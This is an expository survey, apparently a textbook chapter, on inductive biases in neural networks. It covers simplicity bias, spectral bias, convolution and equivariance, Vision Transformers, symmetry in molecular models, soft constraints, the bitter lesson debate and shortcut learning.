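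Manome and colleagues, one of whom first proposed the formula, applied it to a different kind of learner, which keeps one or more typical examples, or *prototypes*, for each label and gives a new case the label of the nearest one. During training, it moves a prototype towards each new example of its label, moving it less as confidence in the label grows. Each example changes the confidence in only one label under ordinary conditional probability, but in several under the loosely symmetric formula, so the prototypes settle sooner. After a single pass through the data, the loosely symmetric version learned faster from few examples on two of four datasets, and on all four when it had eight prototypes per label.

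The advantage mostly disappeared with 30 passes. The table shows mean accuracy over 100 trials, alongside the accuracy of the best of three established methods from the same family.

| Dataset | Loosely symmetric version | Best established method |
|---|---|---|
| Glass | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Iris | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| Ionosphere | 87.5% | 87.7% |
| Sonar | 83.3% | 82.4% |

Assuming the trials are independent, the gain on Sonar is only slightly larger than its standard error, while the loss on Iris is about three times its standard error. But the new version needed less tuning because it sets its own learning rate. Manome and colleagues say they have no evidence that their model resembles human thinking, and warn that a stricter version of the two biases can end learning before the prototypes are in the right place.

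## Why neural networks favour simple functions

Take-the-best and tallying estimate very little from the data, which keeps them from fitting chance patterns. Neural networks lack this protection. Many have more weights than training examples, enough to reproduce any set of labels, so one would expect them to overfit badly. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) describes an experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Networks did not take much longer to memorise the random labels than to learn the true ones. Yet networks trained on the true labels classify new photographs well, even without early stopping, dropout or a penalty on large weights.

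Extra weights often help a neural network generalise. In the experiments of *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the data. Classical learning theory can't explain this, because its guarantees depend on how flexible the whole hypothesis space is, and they give no useful limit on error when that space can fit any labels. By Mitchell's argument, the success of such networks must come from a preference among the functions that fit the data.

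### From weights to functions

Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same function. For example, a single unit might classify messages by two facts, whether the message contains a link and whether the sender is unknown, each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The unit multiplies each fact by a weight, adds a constant, and labels the message spam if the total is above zero. If the two weights and the constant can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them never label anything spam, and four label everything spam. The other eleven each give a different rule, including the link rule and the stranger rule from the first section.

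Random settings therefore produce one of the two constant rules 16 times in 27. Drawing directly from the 16 possible rules on two facts would produce one only 2 times in 16. The preference is coarse, because the link rule and the stranger rule have one setting each and are therefore equally likely.

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied the same effect in larger networks. They argue that the probability P(f) of drawing weights that compute a function f has an upper limit:

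$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

Here K̃(f) is a computable estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of f, usually obtained by compressing the list of f's outputs. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit, so twenty extra bits lower it by a factor of about a million.

The limit comes from a general result about maps from inputs to outputs. Anyone who has a description of the architecture could in principle list all functions with their probabilities and give shorter codes to the more likely ones. A function with probability 1 in 1,000 would then need a code of about ten bits. Likely functions must therefore have short descriptions if the architecture takes few bits to describe. However, a simple function can still be rare, and the formula does not prove that the probabilities differ at all, so the researchers had to measure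 them.

### Seven yes/no inputs

With seven yes/no inputs there are 2⁷ = 128 cases and 2¹²⁸ possible rules, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with two layers of 40 *ReLU* units, which can compute almost all of these rules. A ReLU unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and recorded which rule each one produced.

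Some rules appeared repeatedly in the ten billion draws. If all rules were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The rules' frequencies followed Zipf's law, in which the tenth most common item is a tenth as common as the first. Under the fitted law, the most common rule appears in about one draw in 89. If the law also holds for rules too rare to appear in the sample, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

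To measure complexity, the researchers wrote each rule as a string of 128 answers and applied *Lempel-Ziv* compression, which saves space by reusing stretches that have already occurred. All the frequent rules had low complexity. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the rule, gave similar results, though they sometimes differed on individual rules.

A preference for certain functions also yields a guarantee about new cases. Let m be the number of training examples and P(U) the probability that random weights label all of them correctly. Suppose training amounts to picking at random among the weight settings that fit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error ε then satisfies

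$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \;\le\; \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

If random weights match 10,000 two-class labels only as often as coin tosses would, with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the formula gives an error limit of 50 percent, no better than guessing. If the probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit falls to about 7 percent (at δ = 0.01). For a convolutional network sorting handwritten digits into two groups, Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated a limit of 13.4 percent, and the actual error was 2.3 percent. For CIFAR-10 the limit was 48.5 percent and the error 32.0 percent. The limits rise and fall with the actual errors, although the CIFAR-10 limit is nearly useless as a guarantee. The limits also depend on the assumption about training, which the researchers tested directly only on the small network with seven inputs.

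### Weakening the preference

These experiments showed that networks favour simple functions and that they generalise, but not that the preference causes the generalisation. Testing this requires changing the preference and seeing whether generalisation changes with it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) made this possible in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by replacing ReLU units with *tanh* units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. When the initial weights are small, the units mostly work on the nearly straight middle of the curve. Large weights push them towards the ends, where a slight change in the input can flip the output, and a stack of such layers tends to produce complicated functions.

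The researchers drew the initial weights from a bell curve with standard deviation σ and compared σ = 1 with σ = 8 in a ten-layer network. They trained each version on 64 of the 128 cases until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rules fit the 64 training cases, and a learner that picks one of these rules at random does no better than chance on the other 64. On simple target rules, the network with σ = 1 generalised well and the one with σ = 8 did significantly worse. On very complex targets, both did poorly.

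The size of the effect is surprising, because the researchers estimated that even at σ = 8 the simplest rules were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule. The explanation is that the number of rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of a single rule halves with each bit, the two changes cancel, and random weights produce simple and complex rules about equally often. Mingard and colleagues found nearly this at σ = 1. If the probability instead falls as 2 to the power of −0.8K, where K is the complexity in bits, then rules 50 bits more complex are collectively about 1,000 times as likely, and the learner will usually find a needlessly complicated rule that fits.

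Mingard and colleagues also discarded every solution above some maximum complexity. Raising this maximum steadily increased the random learner's error but hardly affected the network with σ = 1, which rarely produced the more complex solutions. Physicists and computer scientists call such a preference a *soft* bias, as opposed to a hard limit on which functions the learner can consider. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), Andrew Gordon Wilson's 2025 position paper, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, sums up the lessons of deep learning as a "soft simplicity bias". Wilson, a co-author of Goldblum and colleagues' study, argues that a flexible model with such a preference can fit noise when it has to and still generalise from structured data, and that this is not unique to neural networks. The high-degree polynomial in the first section, with its growing penalty on higher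 terms, is one example.

Large initial weights also alter the course of training, which raises a doubt about the experiment. Mingard and colleagues partly address this by combining the preference measured in untrained networks with a calculation of how often rules of each complexity fit the training data. The combination predicted the complexity of the rules that trained networks found, at both values of σ, without simulating the training. They could not repeat the calculation for images, but larger initial weights again led to more errors on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

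### Networks that spell out a formula

Compressing a list of answers measures complexity without reference to how a network works. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, describes a small network whose complexity can be read directly from its weights. Every first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1. Each first-layer unit tests for one combination of facts, such as "has a link and does not have an attachment", and the output is yes if any of these combinations is present, though a final switch can reverse all the answers. The network therefore represents a logical formula made of "and" clauses joined by "or".

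The length of a formula is the number of facts it mentions, counting repeats. The link rule has length 1 and the stranger rule has length 2. Each mention takes exactly one non-zero first-layer weight, so the length of the shortest formula for a rule equals the smallest number of these weights that can compute it. For weights of this kind, that number also equals the sum of their squares.

*Weight decay*, the penalty on squared weights familiar from ridge regression, strengthens the preference for simple rules that random weights already have. In the thesis, a penalty of strength λ multiplies the probability of ending with a given rule by roughly e to the power of −λK, where K is the length of the rule's shortest formula. At λ = 0.01, a rule whose shortest formula needs 100 more mentions becomes a further 2.7 times less likely.

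Mingard tested this with *parity* rules, which are true when an odd number of the chosen facts hold. Parity on k facts needs a formula of length k × 2ᵏ⁻¹, which is 32 for four facts and 448 for seven. He trained the network with a random search that favours low error, because gradient descent cannot be applied directly to such weights. The network eventually learned parity on up to four facts without weight decay. Adding weight decay made it more accurate, and for four facts it then recovered the shortest formula exactly. It never beat chance on parity of all seven facts, and more training data made its answers worse. This is probably because changing any single fact reverses the right answer, so a network that tends to give similar cases similar labels is wrong more consistently when it has trained on more of a case's neighbours.

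### Slow variation first

*Spectral bias* concerns the order in which a network learns the parts of a function, rather than the function it ends up with. During training, networks usually fit the low-frequency components first. These components come from breaking the function into waves of different frequencies. If house prices fall gradually with distance from a city centre and also jump up and down from street to street, the gradual fall is a low-frequency component and the jumps are high-frequency ones.

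For extremely wide networks trained on squared error in very small steps, theory explains why. The error splits into components that shrink independently, and after training time t the share of component k that remains is

$$e^{-\eta\gamma_k t},$$

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and γ_k is a constant that depends on the architecture and the inputs. In common networks γ_k is largest for slowly varying components. If one component has a constant of 1 and another of 0.01, more than 95 percent of the second remains when the first has shrunk to 1 percent. Ordinary networks are narrower and their γ_k change as they learn, so the formula is only a guide to them.

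A few wrong labels scattered among correct ones create abrupt local changes in the function being learned, and the network fits these labels late. This is one reason early stopping works. If training continues until the error on the training data is zero, the network fits the wrong labels too.

*Transformers*, the networks behind most language models, typically learn the effects of a few inputs acting together before effects that depend on many inputs, according to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025).

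### Gradient descent or architecture

Spectral bias appears while gradient descent trains a particular architecture, so it could come from gradient descent or from the architecture. Researchers disagree about which matters more for generalisation.

Gradient descent can favour one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Suppose a model adds up two inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and the answer 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit perfectly. Gradient descent from zero changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so it ends at 1 and 1, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. If it starts at 1 and −1, it ends at 2 and 0. The data and the model do not favour either solution, so the difference comes entirely from the procedure and its starting point. This preference is an *implicit bias*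 because no one wrote it into the error that training reduces.

Theorists have proved similar results for more complicated cases. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) lists proofs that gradient methods tend towards solutions with small weights, with a wide margin between classes, or in flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. It also points out that this evidence is weak because each proof concerns a specific combination of training method and measure of error, while networks generalise well under many combinations.

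Evidence that architecture contributes to the preference for simple functions comes from untrained networks. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many small networks and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by their frequencies, the degree of the polynomials needed to describe them, and their compressibility. Networks with ReLU units almost always computed simple functions, at every depth and weight size they tried. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose sharply with depth and with larger weights. Complexity fell with two common components, connections that let a layer's input bypass the layer and a step that rescales the signals inside the network. Making layers wider had no effect. An untrained transformer, GPT-2, produced fairly compressible sequences, and changing its units affected their complexity much as it had in the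 small networks.

These measurements show that some neural networks favour simple functions even before training, while others lack this preference. Teney and colleagues built an architecture with no preference among frequencies. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new cases. Their results do not show how much gradient descent adds in an architecture that already favours simple functions.

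Training without gradients can test whether gradient descent causes the preference for simple functions. In *guess and check*, a researcher draws random weights until a network labels every training example correctly, then tests it on new cases. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that such networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. They proposed the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that among weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well far outnumber those that don't, so almost any search will find one. Teney and colleagues could reproduce the result with a different measure of error, but not with their preference-free architecture, which suggests that the architecture is the cause.

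Later tests gave conflicting results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein found guess and check clearly worse than gradient descent after correcting for the initial weights and the scale of the error. But Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, because the number of guesses needed soon becomes too large as examples are added. A study with far more data supported the hypothesis, using a method from physics to estimate the number of good solutions.

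Pakman and colleagues tested the range in between. They used networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1. Their program moved through the possible settings of the weights by flipping a few at a time. The more often it had visited a combination of training and test accuracy, the less likely it was to accept a move to a setting with that combination. From the correction needed to make the program visit all combinations equally, they could work out how many settings produce each combination. The longest run took 645 hours. The table shows test accuracy for their basic network, where chance is 10 percent. Gradient descent used all the training examples at every step.

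| Images | Training examples | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

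Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's preference explains more as data accumulate. The random networks show that the architecture is enough for substantial generalisation. It is less clear whether the advantage of gradient descent fades, because gaps in accuracy tend to shrink as both methods approach 100 percent. The random network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 handwritten digits and 2.2 times as many with 600, but for clothing the ratio fell from about 1.7 to 1.4. The results rule out the strong claim that any search would do as well as gradient descent, at least for small networks with this little data.

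Madhow and Wang approach the question with a proof. They imagine a learner that picks uniformly at random among all weight settings that fit the data, within a bounded range. They call it the "dumbest possible" learning rule, and no one could run it in practice. Suppose that a small ReLU network of width w and depth d can compute the true function, and that the learner uses a larger one of width W and depth D. Its probability of a wrong prediction on a new case then shrinks with the number of examples n roughly as

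$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. The small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, because units that barely affect the output can have almost any incoming weights. Settings that contain it therefore outnumber those that fit the data by accident. A version of the proof even allows for some wrong labels, which the learner has to reproduce.

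So in principle, a network can generalise even if its training procedure has no bias towards solutions that generalise. The proof does assume something about the world, namely that a small network can compute the true function or come very close to it. It also gives only an upper limit on the error, so gradient descent may still need far fewer examples, as it did in Pakman and colleagues' experiments.

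### Simple by which measure

All these results depend on what counts as simple. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) measures simplicity by *entropy*, which is zero if a rule always gives the same answer and one bit if the answer is yes in exactly half of all cases. It proves that the preference for low entropy grows with the number of ReLU layers in infinitely wide networks. But entropy and formula length can rank rules quite differently, as five rules on seven facts show.

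| Rule | Entropy (bits) | Length of shortest formula |
|---|---|---|
| Always no | 0 | 0 |
| Yes if all seven facts hold | 0.07 | 7 |
| Yes if the first fact holds | 1 | 1 |
| Yes if at least four facts hold | 1 | 140 |
| Yes if an odd number of facts hold | 1 | 448 |

A person can state any of these rules in a short sentence. The fourth rule needs a long formula in the network from Mingard's thesis, but a single ordinary unit can compute it by adding up the seven facts and checking whether the total exceeds 3.5. Which rules are simple for a network depends on its building blocks, much as a program's length depends on the programming language.

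*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* objects to the name "Occam's razor" because of a gap in the theory. Classical theorems link the simplicity of a whole hypothesis space to generalisation, but the newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of a single function, for which the paper finds no such theorem. Valle Pérez and colleagues' guarantee does not fill this gap, since it holds for any preference fixed before the data are seen, including a preference for complicated functions. It is useful only when random weights are fairly likely to produce the training labels, whether or not the resulting function is simple.

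How simple an image feature is for a neural network can differ greatly from how simple it is for a person. Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which a handwritten digit and a band of colour both predicted the answer. A person could use either at a glance, but the colour was much simpler for the networks. Those with the strongest bias towards simple functions relied on the colour instead of the digit.

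## Assumptions built into network architecture

Many common networks are biased towards simple functions, whether or not their designers intend it. Designers can add more specific assumptions by deciding which numbers in a network depend on which others and which connections share a weight. Training by gradient descent can't undo these decisions, because it changes only the values of the weights.

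### Convolution

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, since each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. Suppose the first layer of a network turns the photograph into 64 *feature maps* of the same size. A feature map is a grid of numbers that gives the strength of some pattern, such as a vertical edge, at each position. The 64 maps contain 65,536 numbers. If each of these has its own weight for every input number, the layer needs 3,072 × 65,536 weights, or about 201 million. (This leaves out the constants that each unit adds, which engineers confusingly call "biases" as well.)

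Two assumptions built into a *convolutional* layer reduce the number of weights it needs. The first is that nearby pixels are related, so each output number depends only on the 3 by 3 block of pixels around its own position. That takes 27 weights per output number, or about 1.8 million altogether. The second is that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so all 1,024 positions in a feature map use the same 27 weights, known as a *filter*. With 64 filters, the layer has 1,728 weights.

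A fully connected layer can compute everything a convolutional layer can, by setting most of its weights to zero and repeating the rest. Convolution restricts the functions a layer can compute, but it lets the layer learn from fewer examples. A convolutional layer can learn to detect a vertical edge from examples in one position and then detect it everywhere, whereas a fully connected layer has to learn each position separately, from examples with edges there.

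Stacking layers relaxes the first assumption. Each additional 3 by 3 layer widens the region that affects an output by two pixels, so after 16 layers an output near the centre can depend on the whole photograph. This may partly explain why convolutional networks could classify the tables turned into images in the first section, even though neighbouring pixels in those images had no special relationship.

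### Invariance and equivariance

Moving a cat two pixels to the right in a photograph leaves the correct label unchanged, but moves the cat's outline by two pixels. A function that finds the label should be *invariant* to such shifts, and a function that finds the outline should be *equivariant* to them. For a transformation g of an input x, the definitions are

$$\text{invariant: } f(g\cdot x) = f(x), \qquad \text{equivariant: } f(g\cdot x) = \rho(g)\,f(x),$$

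where ρ(g) is the known change in the output that corresponds to g. A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts, except near the edges of the image. Averaging each of the final feature maps over all positions then makes the output roughly invariant.

Ordinary layers are not equivariant to rotations, meaning that rotating the input does not always rotate the output in the same way. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) gives a small example. A half-turn changes the arrow (1, 1) into (−1, −1). A layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, leaves the first arrow unchanged but turns the second into (0, 0), whereas an equivariant layer would output (−1, −1). A designer who wants rotational equivariance has to use special layers.

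An invariance that does not fit the task can make the task impossible. Suppose a network for reading digits is invariant to half-turns, so it gives the same output for a 6 and for that 6 upside down, which is a 9. It can get at most one of the two right, so its accuracy on a test of such pairs cannot exceed 50 percent, however much data it trains on. The same invariance would be useful for counting cells under a microscope, where the image has no right way up.

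### Images with fewer assumptions

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google (2020) tested how well a network can classify images without most of the assumptions built into convolution. They cut each image into square patches and gave these to a transformer as if they were words. A transformer's main operation is *attention*, which updates the numbers for each patch with a weighted average over all patches, using weights that depend on the patches' contents. Any patch can therefore influence any other from the first layer on, and the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

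Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared the *Vision Transformer* with ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, by pretraining both on image collections of different sizes. The ResNets did better when pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but the Vision Transformer overtook them with larger collections. The researchers also trained on random subsets of their largest collection, which had 303 million images. A small Vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet of similar speed when both trained on 9 million images, but better when both trained on 90 million or more.

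A large Vision Transformer trained on the full collection reached 87.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet. The best ResNet trained on the same images reached 87.5 percent and took almost 15 times as much computation. The training schedules also differed, which may explain some of the difference in computation. In a more controlled comparison, the Vision Transformer matched a ResNet's performance with between a quarter and a half of the computation.

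Trained Vision Transformers had learned some of the assumptions built into convolution. A Vision Transformer adds adjustable numbers to each image patch to mark its position. At first these numbers contained no information about the image's layout, but after training they were similar for neighbouring patches. Some of the attention in the early layers was also concentrated on nearby patches. Networks that combined a convolutional front end with a transformer did slightly better than pure transformers at small scale, but the difference disappeared for larger models.

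Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". That is a fair description of their results, but few fields have hundreds of millions of labelled examples. In chemistry, for instance, a single example may require a long quantum-mechanical calculation.

### Teaching a symmetry with altered copies

An *interatomic potential* predicts the energy of a group of atoms from their types and positions, and simulations use it to calculate the forces on the atoms. Neural networks now make these predictions much faster than quantum-mechanical calculations. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged (invariant) and rotates the forces with it (equivariant). A designer can build this symmetry into the network or teach it through *data augmentation*, which adds transformed copies of the training examples.

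*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many copies each symmetry would take. The estimate is based on the assumption that the energy can change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström, roughly a tenth of the length of a short chemical bond, so the copies must be about that close together. If the furthest atom that matters is 4 ångströms away, the copies must cover the surface of a sphere of that radius, which takes 4π × 4² / 0.1², or about 20,000 rotations.

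| Symmetry | Versions of each structure needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion (reversing every position through a central point) | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shifts within a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Reordering a list of 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³² |

Nearly all current network designs for atomic systems build in symmetry under shifts and reordering of atoms, while several recent ones learn rotational symmetry from data. Large datasets make this easier because they contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations.

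The estimate assumes that a network learns a symmetry only by training on examples spread over the whole range of transformations. A network that learns to use the distances between atoms instead of their absolute positions would need far fewer examples. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) found signs of such general solutions in small transformers that classified three-dimensional shapes. The transformers learned to ignore rotations, shifts and changes of size from a small number of altered copies, and this partly carried over to larger changes than any in training. They needed many more copies for transformations that distort angles, such as stretching, and remained less accurate on them. Combinations of rotations and shifts were also harder than either alone.

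The way attention works helps to explain this. Before scaling, the attention score between two points with positions x_i and x_j is

$$x_i^{\top} B\, x_j,$$

where training determines the matrix B. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the lengths of the two position vectors and the angle between them, and a rotation changes none of these. Training therefore only has to find a suitable B. With 16 rotated copies of each shape, the attention weights barely changed when the researchers rotated new shapes. So even a plain transformer has a head start on some symmetries, although nobody designed it for them.

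### Symmetry at scale

AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules they bind to, is the best-known model to give up a built-in symmetry. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, was equivariant. According to Lippmann and Hamprecht, the developers found in 2024 that the network did not need equivariance to rotations and shifts, and left it out to keep the design simple. A leading model can therefore do without the constraint, but finding out whether an equivariant version trained with the same resources would have been better or worse requires training both kinds of network at several sizes.

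Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, ran such a comparison with two transformers, one ordinary and one equivariant. The task was to predict how rigid objects move as they fall and collide. The equivariant transformer's error was about half that of the ordinary one at every computing budget, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. In both cases, the lowest error L achievable with a budget C followed a *power law*:

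$$L = \frac{F}{C^{\gamma}}.$$

The exponents γ were 0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one. These were too close to distinguish statistically, so the equivariant transformer's advantage did not change noticeably with scale. The advantage was much larger when training examples were scarce, but data augmentation closed that gap if the ordinary transformer trained on the examples thousands of times.

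With a scaling exponent of 0.268, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. But Brehmer and colleagues used theoretical operation counts, and two networks with the same count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten. Equivariant layers tend to run less efficiently on current hardware, so their advantage could be much smaller in practice.

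Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that grows with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures and measured operations and hours of computing time. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents.

| Network | Geometric information it uses | Exponent γ | Error left after a tenfold increase in computation |
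|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | relative positions, as ordinary numbers | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | vectors | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | more detailed descriptions of direction | 0.403 | 40% |

Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the ratio of the unconstrained network's error to eSEN's by 1.8. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not rely on the model to learn symmetry, especially at scale.

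However, the last three networks all have built-in rotational symmetry, and their exponents differ from each other far more than EGNN's differs from the unconstrained network's. eSEN's exponent also rose when the researchers gave it more detailed directional features without changing its symmetry. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from a richer description of geometry. The unconstrained network may also have been a weak competitor. It was not a transformer, because the researchers found ordinary transformers unstable on this task.

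Bigi and colleagues did use a transformer, which they applied to the surroundings of each atom, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They report that on large datasets, networks without built-in rotational symmetry can be faster and more accurate than networks with it, though they often need more passes through the data. Their remaining errors depend slightly on a molecule's orientation, but rotating the molecule at random before each step of a simulation can keep these errors from building up.

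Lippmann and Hamprecht call the evidence on building in equivariance conflicting. Their own group built it in by rotating each atom's surroundings to a standard orientation before processing them. Models built this way improved faster as data increased, but data augmentation could be more accurate when data were scarce. This reverses the usual expectation that built-in assumptions help most with little data. They advise against a general rule of always or never enforcing equivariance, and ask for more side-by-side comparisons.

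### Soft constraints

A designer who is unsure whether a symmetry holds exactly can encourage it without enforcing it. A *soft constraint* adds a penalty to the error that training reduces:

$$\text{total} = \text{training error} + \lambda \times \text{average of } \big(f(x) - f(g\cdot x)\big)^2.$$

With λ = 0 the network is unconstrained, and as λ grows it approaches exact invariance.

The digits 6 and 9 show how penalising a network for breaking a symmetry differs from building the symmetry in. A half-turn changes a 6 into a 9, so a network with this symmetry built in must give both digits the same output. Suppose instead that the correct output is 1 for a 6 and −1 for a 9, and that training minimises the average squared error plus a penalty. The penalty is λ times the average squared difference between the outputs for an image and for the same image after a half-turn. The total is lowest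 when the outputs are 1/(1 + 4λ) and −1/(1 + 4λ). With λ = 0.1, these are about 0.71 and −0.71, so the network still tells the digits apart, but with a smaller margin. Unlike the effect of a Bayesian prior, this shrinkage does not weaken with more data, because the penalty applies to every example.

Soft constraints suit particle physics. The laws of physics are the same whatever an observer's orientation or constant speed, which physicists call *Lorentz symmetry*. Detector data follow this symmetry only approximately, because a detector distorts measurements and misses some particles. Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, trained transformers on 200,000 *jets*, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, to distinguish those that start with a gluon from those that start with a W boson. Training penalised one version, with λ = 0.1, for differences between its output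 for a jet and its output for the same jet as measured by an observer moving at another speed.

Glowacki then replaced the W boson jets with jets from Z bosons, which are similar, and from top quarks, which are quite different. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over three training runs.

| Test | Unconstrained | With soft constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gluon or W boson (as in training) | 94.24% ± 0.24 | 94.00% ± 0.09 |
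| Gluon or Z boson | 76.56% ± 0.64 | 78.35% ± 1.86 |
| Gluon or top quark | 52.58% ± 0.28 | 54.07% ± 0.03 |

Glowacki concludes that the soft constraint makes what the network learns more general. The evidence for this is weak, because the gain on Z bosons is no larger than the variation between runs, and both versions are barely better than guessing on top quarks.

Glowacki also reports that the constrained network was more robust to noise in the particles' momentum and that a smaller network could imitate it more closely. He takes the closer imitation as a sign that the constrained network computes a simpler function. Both results compare only the best network of each kind. Smaller outputs could also explain the second result, because Glowacki measured imitation by the squared difference between raw outputs, which would shrink with the outputs even if the function were no simpler. A penalty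 of this kind can shrink the outputs, as it did for the digits.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested a soft constraint at larger scale by adding the error on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. Each training step then required about six times as much computation, and the scaling exponent for computation did not change. They tried only one kind of penalty, so others might do better.

### The bitter lesson

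In the essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building human knowledge into their systems. He claims that over 70 years the most effective methods have been general ones that use computation, "and by a large margin". He attributes this to the steadily falling price of computation. Researchers who build in human knowledge usually plan as if their computing power were fixed, but much more soon becomes available, and general methods can use it.

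In *A Better Lesson*, a reply to Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) pointed out that convolution, the basis of deep learning's most celebrated success at the time, is itself human knowledge built into a network. He expected that making networks learn it would increase the computation needed for training by orders of magnitude. The Vision Transformer cast doubt on this a year later. It needed less computation than convolutional networks of the same accuracy, although it needed far more images to outperform them. The test was incomplete because a Vision Transformer still applies the same weights to every patch, and so retains part of the assumption built into convolution.

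Whether Sutton's argument applies to an assumption depends on how the assumption's benefit changes with scale. In the Vision Transformer experiments, the convolutional networks levelled off sooner as data increased, as he would expect. In Brehmer and colleagues' experiments, the equivariant networks had a constant advantage, equivalent to 13 times as much computation. Fewer than four doublings of computing power would make up for that, although an equivariant network could use the extra power too. If Ngo and Ravanbakhsh are right that symmetry improves the exponent, more computing power makes the assumption more valuable and does not help the general method catch up.

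Some built-in assumptions are likely to remain. Lippmann and Hamprecht note that transformers, the usual example of a general method, build in equivariance to reordering unless the designer adds information about position. Bigi and colleagues estimate that learning this symmetry from reordered copies of the training data would take more than a hundred doublings of computing power for just 30 atoms.

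## How models learn shortcuts

A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so a convolutional network cannot easily classify an object by its position. A fully connected network has no such restriction. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when the researchers placed the objects elsewhere, because it had learned where the objects were instead of what they looked like.

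At least three rules distinguish the stars from the moons in the training pictures. A model can use shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules also work on new pictures of the same kind, so testing on those pictures cannot show which rule the model learned. A model that relies on location makes errors when the objects are moved, and one that counts pixels makes errors when they are resized.

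Geirhos and colleagues therefore define a *shortcut* by the tests that a rule passes and fails.

| Kind of rule | Training data | New data of the same kind | Data after a distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative rule | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitted rule | passes | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | passes | passes | fails |
| Intended rule | passes | passes | passes |

A shortcut relies on a *spurious feature*, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not after a distribution shift. A *robust feature* keeps predicting the label after the shift. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the shift. For example, location would keep predicting the label if stars and moons always stayed in their corners.

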